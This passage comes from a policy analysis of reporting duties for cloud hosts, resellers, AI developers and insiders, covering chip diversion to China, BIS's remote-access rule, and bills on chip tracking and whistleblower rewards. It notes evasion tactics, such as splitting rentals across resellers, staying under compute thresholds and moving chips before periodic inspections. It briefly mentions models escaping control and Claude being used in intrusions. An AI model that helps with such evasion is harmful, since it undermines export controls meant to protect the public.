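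A duty for evaluators should therefore be narrow. It could cover a short list of facts, such as a serious incident that the developer was legally required to report and didn't, or a customer the developer kept serving after its own staff had identified the customer as building a weapon. The evaluator would tell the developer first and give it a day to report, as section 10A does, and would keep ordinary criticism for its published assessment. Engineers could then discuss most failures freely and would know in advance which ones the evaluator would have to report.

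## Cloud hosts and resellers: reporting diverted computing power and misuse of models

Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to a model deal with dangerous customers directly, whereas an evaluator learns about them second-hand, from a developer's records or staff.

A data-centre company in Johor buys servers from an American manufacturer and rents them out. The manufacturer has to ask who will use the machines but never meets the users, and a reseller puts another company between them. Because the host is a party to both deals, it is less neutral than a bank or an escrow agent. Under the November 2026 rule, a host that rents too much computing power to a Chinese company without a licence breaks the law itself, so if it reports the customer late, it also reports its own offence.

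### What a host can see

A host needs some facts about every customer simply to run the service and send the bills:

- *Identity:* the customer's name, address and contact details, and the internet addresses it logs in from.
- *Payment:* who pays, from which country, and whether the payer is the customer.
- *Volume:* how many servers the customer uses, and how much electricity and network traffic they need.
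- *Timing:* when the work starts and stops, and whether it is steady or fluctuates.

Training a model tends to keep every machine busy for weeks, while a service for the public is used less when its users are asleep. That daily pattern can be a clue to where the users live, but here it can't distinguish users in Johor from users in Shanghai, because both cities are in the same time zone.

None of this shows a model's purpose or who will receive it. Large customers often rent bare servers, install their own software and encrypt their files, so the host cannot easily read their work even if the contract allows it. To the host, a Singaporean firm training a model for a company in Shenzhen looks the same as one training a model for itself.

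Resale splits information about customers and their server use between the data-centre company and the resellers. The data-centre company sees which servers are busy but may know only the reseller's name. Each reseller knows its own customers but not anyone else's. If a Shenzhen company rented 60 servers from each of two resellers, through different subsidiaries, neither reseller would know that the company had 120 in total.

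The reseller also has a strong reason not to ask. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, a customer with 120 eight-chip servers would pay about $1.4 million a month, or 60% of the most the reseller could earn from the site.

### Two proposals for reports by hosts

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require hosts to check large customers much as banks do. It argues that rented computing power is easier to control than chips, because a host can limit how much a customer gets and cut it off at any time. The government would first set a threshold for computing power, high enough to spare most customers and adjustable as the technology changed. Hosts would keep records on customers above it and report "high-risk entities". The government would need staff who could administer the scheme,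 and other countries would have to adopt something similar, because customers could otherwise go abroad.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to report when they knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Providers would have had 15 days to file a report with the customer's name, its payment method, and the estimated size and dates of the training run.

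Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same checks and report to the American provider, also within 15 days. The provider would then have passed the reports to the department within 30 days of the transaction. For a two-month training run that began on 1 June, the reseller's report might not have reached the provider until 16 June or the department until 1 July, halfway through the run.

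The department wanted hosts to report every foreign training run of a certain kind, whether or not the customer seemed suspicious, whereas Egan and Heim wanted hosts to identify high-risk customers. The department's approach would spare hosts a difficult judgement, but what they had to report would depend on where the government set the threshold. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal had provisionally set it at models that needed more than 10²⁶ calculations, trained on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100 chips, compared with the 1,600 in Johor.

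President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The identity checks did not depend on that order, because a 2021 order had called for them. The department does not appear to have issued a final version of either part, so American hosts have neither duty.

### The rule on remote access

In November 2026, BIS departed from the advice on cloud computing it had first given in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By then, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced chips, partly because of rentals to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

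The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has applied since 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre may be anywhere. If the data centre starts serving such a customer only after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence.

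The 2024 proposal covered American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian company with its own servers. The new rule covers that company because it applies wherever the chips go.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and takes the highest result. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so:

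1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

A customer therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, close to the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA takes from TechCrunch. At eight chips per server, that chip would be in the 95th of the 200 servers in Johor. The newer Nvidia B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would be enough. WilmerHale points out that the threshold is less than half of what the previous administration's abandoned rule would have let a company export without a licence.

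TPP measures speed, not total work. A Chinese company that rents 90 servers for a year stays under the limit, while one that rents 100 servers for a week crosses it, even though the first gets about 47 times as much computing done. The rule adds together capacity at data centres that pool resources over a network, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether a host must also add up the access of separate restricted customers. If hosts don't have to, two Chinese companies could each rent 50 servers in Johor without a licence.

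### What suppliers and hosts must tell each other

A supplier that ships without a licence must give the recipient a written notice. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must mainly state that anyone who provides a restricted company with computing power above the threshold will need to obtain a licence. It must also refer the recipient to BIS's guidance on checking customers. A host that has received the notice will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the licence requirement.

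The supplier's records of the data centre's customer checks must cover whether companies or people in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control the customers or the customers' own customers. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or supplies them to it.

If a data centre won't answer a supplier's questions, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, so the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping. Suppose the manufacturer asks the Johor company who will rent its servers, and the company replies that its reseller's customer list is confidential. The manufacturer can press for the list, apply for a licence or cancel the sale. If it cancels, it doesn't have to tell BIS why, and the Johor company can approach another supplier with a more convincing answer.

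The rule gave data centres already serving restricted companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applying by then is not enough. If BIS took 60 days to decide, a host would have to apply by 19 December. A host that applies identifies the customer to BIS, but one that drops the customer instead reports nothing, and the customer may move to a host that asks fewer questions.

Exporters' monthly reports on licence-free shipments to American-headquartered recipients cover Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well as Malaysia. According to National Law Review, the reports are due by the first business day of the next month and must include any additional users, the chips' TPP and the date of each transaction. A shipment on 2 March could therefore go unreported until 1 April.

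### Reports, but not of suspicion

Several of these duties produce information for BIS, but none of them requires a company to report that it suspects someone else of diversion.

| Provision | Who acts | Who receives the information | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Supplier or host | BIS | A plan to supply a restricted company above the threshold |
| Written notice | Supplier | The recipient of the chips | A shipment without a licence |
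| Customer checks | Supplier, with answers from the data centre | The supplier, which must be able to produce them | A planned shipment to a foreign data centre |
| Monthly report | Exporter | BIS | A shipment under the exclusion for American-headquartered companies |
| Recommender filing | Supplier | BIS | Use of the exclusion for commercial recommender systems |
| Self-disclosure | A company that has broken the rules | BIS | Encouraged, not required |

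The recommender filing comes closest to a report on a customer. Katten notes that the filing must identify the customer, the computing power the customer gets and the checks the supplier has made. But the supplier files it to claim an exclusion, so it will describe a customer the supplier considers harmless or wants BIS to consider harmless.

Self-disclosure is the most awkward item for hosts. BIS maintains that a rule already required a licence to export chips on behalf of a restricted company that would remotely use more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to come forward. National Law Review traces the claim to a 2023 rule that did not expressly mention computing sold as a service, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A host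 that relied on BIS's published advice in 2025 to give such a customer 120 of its 200 servers, or 60% of capacity, would now have to decide whether to disclose something it thought was legal.

A host therefore needs to be able to report before it commits an offence. The best time is when a customer asks for capacity, because BIS could not yet penalise the host for anything. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could add a reporting duty to the final version. If a customer asked for more than, say, half the threshold and refused to say who owned it or whom the computing power was for, the host or reseller would have to tell BIS within two working days, and before switching on the servers. The duty would depend on the customer's refusal, so the host would not have to guess at its motives. Using half the threshold would also make it harder for a customer to stay just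 below the limit.

BIS could act on such reports quickly. The rule lets it notify a particular company that it needs a licence for specified items, so it could stop a supplier's next shipment without publicly disclosing what a host had reported. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department helped write the rule. The Treasury already receives banks' suspicious activity reports, so inexperience with such reporting is unlikely to be why hosts have no similar duty.

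It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would expressly give it that power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the rule on 18 November, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it. A host challenging the rule could cite BIS's past support for the bill as evidence that BIS thought it needed new authority. BIS could reply that it is only regulating what people do with American chips. The bill would not create a duty to report suspicions, so Congress would have to add one or give BIS clear authority to impose one.

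### Resold accounts and copied models

Model providers can usually see more than hosts can. They can screen customers' requests automatically and have staff read the worrying ones, although some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no record.

Resale can hide the customer here too. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and had trained their own models on the answers. It said some of the access came through services that resell accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. The evidence lay in connections between accounts, which a developer can look for but a small reseller with a few hundred accounts might miss.

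Anthropic told other developers, cloud providers and government authorities what it had found. In the same month OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China accusing DeepSeek of copying its models. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and outsiders can't inspect the account records, so some caution about the accusations is reasonable. Still, it seems unlikely that the 24,000 fraudulent accounts were invented.

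No reporting law compelled either disclosure. Copying a model through its outputs breaks the provider's terms of use, but it isn't clear which authority would handle it. The case for requiring developers to report it is also weak, because they are the victims and already have reason to complain. Resellers don't have that incentive, but developers can require them by contract to identify their customers and report bulk use by anyone who won't explain it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for foreign cloud resellers would be a reasonable template.

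### Dangerous use

A developer has less reason to report misuse of its model when the victim is a third party. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic had noticed the activity about two months earlier, in mid-September. Before publishing its account, it closed the accounts involved, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. OpenAI publishes similar reports. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024.

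Another case shows the weakness of relying on the company's judgement. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a user in Canada for violent content. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided the evidence did not point to a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards, and later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria.

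OpenAI closes many accounts over violent content, and nobody outside the company knows how many belong to novelists, angry teenagers or people in distress who never hurt anyone. Without that number, we can't tell how much harm a lower threshold would do, so we can't conclude that the first one was too high.

| Disclosure | First told | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on attempted break-ins, 2025 | Affected organisations and authorities | None known |
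| Anthropic on copied models, 2026 | Other developers, cloud providers and authorities | None known |
| OpenAI on the Tumbler Ridge account | Canadian police, after the killings | None known |
| OpenAI on child sexual abuse material, first half of 2025 | The national clearing house for such reports | Yes |

The last row covers 75,027 reports, compared with 947 in the same period of 2024. OpenAI attributed the rise partly to user growth and new image-upload features, so abuse did not necessarily rise eightyfold.

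State AI safety laws would have made little difference to the other three, because they do not generally require developers to report a customer who may be planning a crime. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The definition mostly covers stolen model weights, models that escape control, and catastrophes that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Illinois has a similar duty with shorter deadlines.

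### Reporting without searching

OpenAI made its 75,027 reports under 18 U.S.C. 2258A. This law requires a company that provides an online service to the public to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to law enforcement. The company must report as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The law does not require companies to monitor their users or search for the material.

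The division has a constitutional purpose. If the law ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents, who usually need a warrant, and exclude what they found. The same problem can arise if the recipient of a report examines more than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one attachment to an email, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst opened it and looked at three more attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver held that NCMEC had conducted a government search. A report from an AI company should therefore describe what its own staff have already seen.

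The statute also removes a legal obstacle to reporting that hosts may not know about. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that sell computer processing to the public from volunteering customers' records to a US government agency. It makes exceptions for reports to NCMEC, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, protection of the company's own rights or property, and disclosures to which the customer consents, but not for suspected chip diversion. An American host that voluntarily sent BIS a customer's billing records could therefore be breaking the law, unless the customer had agreed to this in the contract. Any new duty to report should include an exception to this ban.

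The main weakness of a duty to report that doesn't require searching is that a company can avoid having to report by not looking. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC, while Google made about 1.47 million and Meta more than 30 million. A public social network generates more reports than private storage, but a gap that wide probably also reflects how hard each company looks.

A large number of reports does not guarantee useful ones. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, mostly from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it had gathered to train models. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not show where the material came from.

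### Does the division suit AI?

The duty to report abuse images is workable because possessing them is nearly always a crime, whatever the owner's reasons, and software can recognise known images. Whether someone is misusing an AI model, by contrast, often depends entirely on their intent, since a vaccine researcher may ask the same question about a virus as somebody who wants to spread it.

Suppose the law required providers to search for attackers and report every match. In a hypothetical case, 100 of a million accounts doing security work belong to attackers, and a filter flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. The provider would report 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. If staff first read the flagged conversations, and reported 80% of the flagged attackers but only 1% of the flagged honest users, the provider would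 report 72 attackers and about 100 honest users. About 42% of its reports would then be correct. That is enough to justify a confidential report but not an arrest.

The duty to report should therefore begin when a human reviewer reaches a conclusion about a user, not when an automated filter flags content. One workable rule, based on a decision companies already make, would require providers to report an account if their reviewers close it because they believe the user is preparing a serious cyberattack, a mass-casualty weapon or a killing. This rule would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account if the reviewers had concluded that the user was preparing to kill somebody, but not if they had only found the content disturbing.

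A provider could try to escape such a duty by leaving dangerous accounts open, so the duty would have to apply once reviewers reached their conclusion, whether or not the provider closed the account. The law would also have to require the provider to keep a record of that conclusion. A provider could still avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers. Providers have other reasons to look for misuse, including their reputations and the harm abuse does to their business, but Apple's 267 reports suggest that these reasons don't motivate every company equally. A legislature worried about this could require the largest providers to have some system for detecting grave misuse and let them choose the method. That would raise the constitutional problem again in a milder form, so starting with the reporting duty alone would be safer.

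The division suits hosts better because the facts that matter most for diversion are outside the customer's files. A host can ask who owns a customer, who is paying and whom the computing power is for, and the November rule already gives suppliers a strong reason to make it ask. It can report a refusal or a false answer without opening those files. It should not have to read customers' code to look for weapons work, which most hosts lack the expertise to judge.

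This would leave almost no way to detect misuse by a customer that downloads a model's weights and runs them on rented servers. The customer sends no requests to the developer, and the host can see only that its machines are busy. Neither company would have anything to report unless the customer gave a false name or an informant came forward.

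## What makes a reporting duty enforceable

A host that must report customers who won't name their owners could say nothing and hope nobody checks, and so could an escrow agent or an inspector. The customer won't complain, and the authority won't know that a report is missing. A reporting duty probably has to meet six conditions to work.

1. *A trigger that someone can check afterwards.* An official who reads the escrow agent's file a year later can see that the Hong Kong payer was missing from the licence application and that no document explains it. The official can't see what the agent privately suspected.
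2. *A named recipient and a deadline.* "Report to BIS's enforcement office within two working days" leaves little room for argument. "Raise concerns promptly" lets an agent say that it mentioned the matter to a salesman, or was about to.
3. *Records that expose silence.* The agent should have to note what it saw, when, and why it did not report. Because a dishonest agent can alter its own notes, an official should also be able to compare them with somebody else's, such as the bank's record of who sent the deposit.
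4. *A penalty* large enough to matter to the firm.
5. *Protection for those who report*, against lawsuits and dismissal, and against the client finding out.
6. *A recipient that acts*, quickly enough to affect the deal.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the escrow company in Johor expects to earn $600,000 from the buyer over the next few years, and would lose all of it if the buyer learned of a report. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the servers will be diverted. If they are, there is a one in ten chance that investigators will find out and trace the case back to what the company knew. Its chance of being caught is therefore 3%. Like the inspector weighing whether to report a client, a company that cares only about money will report only if

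chance of being caught silent × penalty > business lost by reporting

0.03 × penalty > $600,000

so the penalty has to exceed $20 million. The law could set a penalty that high, but a small escrow company couldn't pay it. If the company is worth $5 million, its owners can lose no more than that by letting it go bankrupt. They would then compare an expected loss of $150,000 with $600,000 of business, and say nothing.

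Basing the duty on facts in the agent's file can raise the chance of being caught, because the authority can inspect files at random without waiting for a smuggler to make a mistake. An agent that fails to report those facts is in breach whether or not the servers ever leave Johor. If the authority inspects 15% of files and an inspection always reveals the omission, the penalty needs to exceed only $4 million to deter the omission.

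If the authority keeps the report secret and the buyer has a one in four chance of guessing who made it, the company's expected loss of business falls from $600,000 to $150,000. A safe harbour like the one banks have, or an indemnity in the escrow contract, would also save the company legal costs.

A reward works less directly, because American programmes generally pay individuals, so the escrow company's staff might get the money but the company would not. If three employees know about the Hong Kong payment and each has a 10% chance of telling BIS, the company's chance of being caught rises from 15% to about 38% (1 − 0.85 × 0.9³).

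| Measures in place | Expected business lost | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | 3% | $20 million |
| Records and random inspections | $600,000 | 15% | $4 million |
| Records and secrecy | $150,000 | 15% | $1 million |
| Records, secrecy and rewards for staff | $150,000 | 38% | About $400,000 |

The percentages are invented, and some companies will report because they think it right. But the table shows why a large fine alone may achieve little. A company's decision also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, so an authority that inspects files should make its inspections widely known.

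### Crying wolf

A heavy fine can also cause too much reporting. The economist Előd Takáts explained how in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a model of banks that report money laundering.

In the model, a bank examines each transaction and estimates how likely it is to be criminal. It then decides whether to report it. The government sees the report but not the estimate behind it, and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It also discovers some crimes without any report, and fines the bank for having missed them. A bank that reports an honest customer pays nothing. The bank therefore files whenever

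chance of crime × chance of discovery × fine > cost of filing.

As the fine for failing to report rises, a bank will report less and less suspicious transactions. The government gets more reports, but each is less informative. If the fine is large enough, the bank reports every transaction, which is no more helpful than reporting none. The bank also has little reason to examine its customers, since it will report them whatever it finds.

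The earlier invented example of 10,000 chip deals, 200 of them diverted, shows the size of the effect. Deals with both a strange payer and too little power have an 86% chance of diversion. The chance is about 18% with only too little power, 11% with only a strange payer, and 0.4% with neither. Suppose a report costs $6,000 to prepare, the client never learns of it, and the authority discovers one diversion in ten on its own. Suppose also that the authority can investigate 70 reports a year and picks them at random.

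| Fine for a missed diversion | Lowest chance of diversion worth reporting | Reports | Correct reports | Diversions found in 70 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 60% | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| $400,000 | 15% | 296 | 100 | 24 |
| $1 million | 6% | 836 | 160 | 13 |
| $20 million | 0.3% | 10,000 | 200 | 1 |

Without secrecy, the escrow company does not report at all until the fine reaches $20 million. Once its reports are secret, the same fine makes it report every customer. A legislature that makes reports secret should therefore reduce the fine at the same time.

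The result depends on the authority being unable to tell a strong report from a weak one. If it could pick out the 70 most suspicious deals, it would find about 60 diversions whatever the fine. The written explanations in bank reports should help it do this, but a bank that fears a fine has reason to make every report sound alarming.

Takáts suggested lowering fines or charging a fee for each report. With a fine of $1 million, a fee of $9,000 would raise the reporting threshold from 6% back to 15%. A fee seems unwise for chip deals, where most intermediaries report nothing. Fining firms for ignoring a listed trigger would be better than fining them for missing a diversion. An agent would then gain nothing by reporting a deal that had no trigger, however large the fine. However, firms would report every payer mismatch mechanically, and smugglers would learn the list.

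### Millions of reports from banks

Takáts found American data consistent with his model. After the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, banks faced heavier fines and filed many more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. FinCEN received about 4.7 million SARs in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly twice as many as in 2019. Spending ten minutes reading each one would occupy more than 400 people full-time, and FinCEN has about 300 employees for all its work.

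Most suspicious activity reports (SARs) sit in a database until an investigator searches for a name. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. Their software and staff had produced about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed about 640,000 SARs. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because banks want less paperwork and so have a reason to play down the reports' value, and because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

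The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in a 2020 report that 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. This is consistent with the previous finding, because most investigators can find the database useful even if most of its contents are never used.

This suggests that excessive reporting does less damage when investigators already have a suspect. A search for "Hao Global" finds the same reports whether the database holds one million others or ten million. The damage is greater when a report is meant to alert investigators to someone they aren't looking for, and greater still if the servers leave port in 17 days. A duty to report diversion is mainly useful for identifying new suspects, so chip reports should not simply be added to the other 4.7 million reports.

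The growth in reports may have causes other than fines, since fraud has increased and software makes it easier to find and report. But the fines are large. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to breaking bank reporting rules, and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN. Over six years, it had failed to monitor about 92% of its transactions by volume. Three networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one launderer gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The total penalty was about twice the roughly $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that FinCEN found the bank had failed to report on time.

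TD's main offence was failing to monitor its customers. The case fits Takáts's model only partly, because fines in the model should encourage banks to monitor as well as to report. Other banks could respond to the case by monitoring their customers more carefully, but it would be cheaper to file reports on any customer who seems slightly unusual.

The case also shows that failures to report can last for years even in an industry with examiners, record-keeping rules and a long list of earlier penalties. An escrow company that nobody examines would risk much less by not reporting.

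### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a duty to report diverted chips, but each version of the bill has weakened it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a controlled chip would have had to "promptly report" credible information that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to put the duty into effect.

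In Johor, the American manufacturer holds the licence, so it would have had to tell BIS if the inspector had told it that 60 servers were missing. The inspector, bank, escrow agent and reseller would have had no duty to report. The manufacturer could have avoided learning about missing servers by not sending an inspector, but once it knew, it would have had difficulty hiding the information.

By March 2026 the trigger had changed. The bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", and someone would have to tell BIS when the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed that month, under which the Commerce Department's final rule "includes" such a requirement. The deadline had grown from 180 days to a year.

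On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) offered the measure as an addition to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. His text says the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so the Commerce Department could carry out the whole Act without requiring anyone to report anything.

Even if it did include the requirement, who must report and how soon would still be undecided. The department would have to ask the public which categories of people the duty should cover. The text sets no deadline in days and allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. A smuggler's accomplice could probably delay a report considerably by spending that time on repairs.

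An official can check whether the trigger occurred, because the log should show whether a server confirmed its location on 3 March. The person reporting also doesn't have to accuse the customer. But mechanisms fail for innocent reasons. If 1% of 100,000 exported chips stopped confirming their location in a month, mostly because of faulty networks, BIS would get 1,000 reports, with perhaps ten real diversions among them.

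Instead of software, the mechanism could be a periodic site inspection or a statement from a reliable company that it still has every chip. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a buyer could move chips before the inspectors arrive. She is right, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that a buyer with notice can do worse. The department could fix this by requiring short-notice visits in its rule.

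The June text's reporting trigger doesn't cover evidence of remote use or of anything that happens before export. If a Shenzhen company rents all 200 servers in Johor, location checks will correctly show every machine in Malaysia. The text also excludes chips still in the United States, so the Hong Kong deposit, which the escrow agent could notice while the servers were still in Los Angeles, would not trigger a report.

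Huizenga's text gives the department a power that might matter more than the reporting clause. The department may keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and may demand the information needed for the register from anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer of the chips. "Physical security" might cover a host, and "oversight" might cover an inspector. Nothing on the list clearly covers a lender or an escrow agent, whereas General Prohibition 10 expressly mentions finance.

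The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported on 4 December that the last senior lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill. The final text was not yet public, but people familiar with the negotiations said the bill had changed little. If it becomes law in December with Huizenga's deadlines, the department will have until about September 2027 to propose a rule and until December 2027 to finish it.

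Nvidia has moved sooner, although it had previously been part of an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where its processors are. This could produce good evidence well before 2027, but unless a rule requires otherwise, Nvidia would decide whether to share it.

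### Rewards for insiders

The second bill relies on employees to report violations. According to Lawfare, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, told American authorities about an export violation only after a research firm found what appeared to be a TSMC-made processor in a Huawei product. By then, millions of chips had shipped. An employee at one of the companies involved may well have suspected the violation earlier, but had no financial reason to report it.

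The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would give such people 10% to 30% of any fine the government collected because of their information. The bill was pending in the House of Representatives in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Informants could be foreigners and could stay anonymous until they claimed the money. If BIS fined the Johor manufacturer the maximum of $120 million and collected all of it, an informant would get between $12 million and $36 million.

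An informant would stand to gain much less from reporting a shell company, because the award is a share of what the government collects and a shell company may have no money. The bill creates the programme to reward information that leads to fines or to the forfeiture of property, but the clause on awards mentions only fines, which may be a drafting error. In the Texas smuggling case the government announced the seizure of more than $50 million worth of chips, and an informant in a similar case might get no share of the seized property.

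Some of the best-placed witnesses could not normally claim an award. The bill excludes information that someone obtained as an employee of a firm that conducts compliance or internal audits for the violator. An inspector whom the Johor buyer hired would probably come under this, and so would the buyer's own compliance staff. There are three exceptions:

- The informant reasonably believed that disclosure was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause significant financial harm.
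- The informant reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since the informant raised the matter internally.

An inspector who found dummy servers could probably rely on the exception for obstruction if an investigation was under way, but one who only found 60 servers missing could not. The exception for financial harm wouldn't help much either, since a diversion in which everyone is paid may harm only national security. The inspector would have to wait 120 days, and the servers could have been moved anywhere by then. Adding diversion itself to the list of exceptions would remove this delay.

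Clerks at the bank or the escrow company do not have this problem, as long as their employer was not the violator's auditor. They would also have reason to report quickly, because the information must be new to the Commerce Department. If the bank reports the Hong Kong payment on Monday, a clerk who reports it on Tuesday gets nothing. A company that knows its staff may report on their own has a good reason to report before they do.

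The bill protects employees from retaliation. An employee who loses a job for reporting could sue for reinstatement, twice the lost pay, and legal costs. The protection doesn't cover anyone who knowingly gives false information. It doesn't cover companies either, so an escrow agent that reported a buyer would get neither an award nor a safe harbour.

This bill imposes duties on the department that receives the reports, which the Chip Security Act does not. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a whistleblower's report was credible and, if it was, to open a formal investigation. It would have to update the informant within 90 days of the report and at least every 90 days afterwards, though it could leave out anything that might compromise the investigation. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* incorrectly gives the interval between later updates as 30 days.

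Sixty days is a useful limit for a complicated fraud but too long to stop a shipment. In the Johor example, a bank clerk who reported on 5 June might hear nothing until 4 August or later, but the servers would have left on 22 June. BIS could act faster, but it should still have a separate, shorter deadline for goods that have not yet left.

| | Bank reports (SARs) | Chip Security Act, June text | Stop Stealing our Chips Act |
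|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to suspect a crime | Mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | None, because reporting is voluntary |
| Deadline to report | Usually 30 days | Left to the rule | None |
| Penalty for silence | Civil and criminal | Export-control penalties, if the rule requires reports | None |
| Protection | Safe harbour for the institution and its staff | Confidentiality under export law | Anonymity and job protection for individuals |
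| Duty on the recipient | No general deadline to act | No deadline to act on a report | Decide on credibility within 60 days |

The two bills would work better together, since one could produce location data and the other could bring forward people willing to explain it. But neither would require a bank, escrow agent or inspector to report suspicions about a deal before the chips are shipped.

The closest test of such rewards is the SEC's whistleblower programme, which offers the same percentages. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. Rewards can evidently produce false alarms too, at least when sending a tip is free. The Senate bill guards against this by letting the department ban people who have sent several reports that weren't credible, and by denying awards for information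 not submitted under penalty of perjury.

*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) estimates how much fraud the programme prevented, which a count of awards can't show. It compares companies that the new rewards exposed to more risk with companies whose staff could already claim rewards under certain state laws, and estimates that the programme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. This suggests that the threat of an informer changes behaviour. But the companies studied had American staff, large assets and years of accounts. The effect may be weaker at a four-month-old company with two directors and no assets, because it has fewer potential informers and less to lose.

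### Megaspeed

An authority can have good information and still do little with it. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for much of the alleged smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate and is the best test of whether BIS acts on what it knows. The company denies wrongdoing, and nobody had announced charges against it by late November 2026.

The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over as lead in a criminal investigation.

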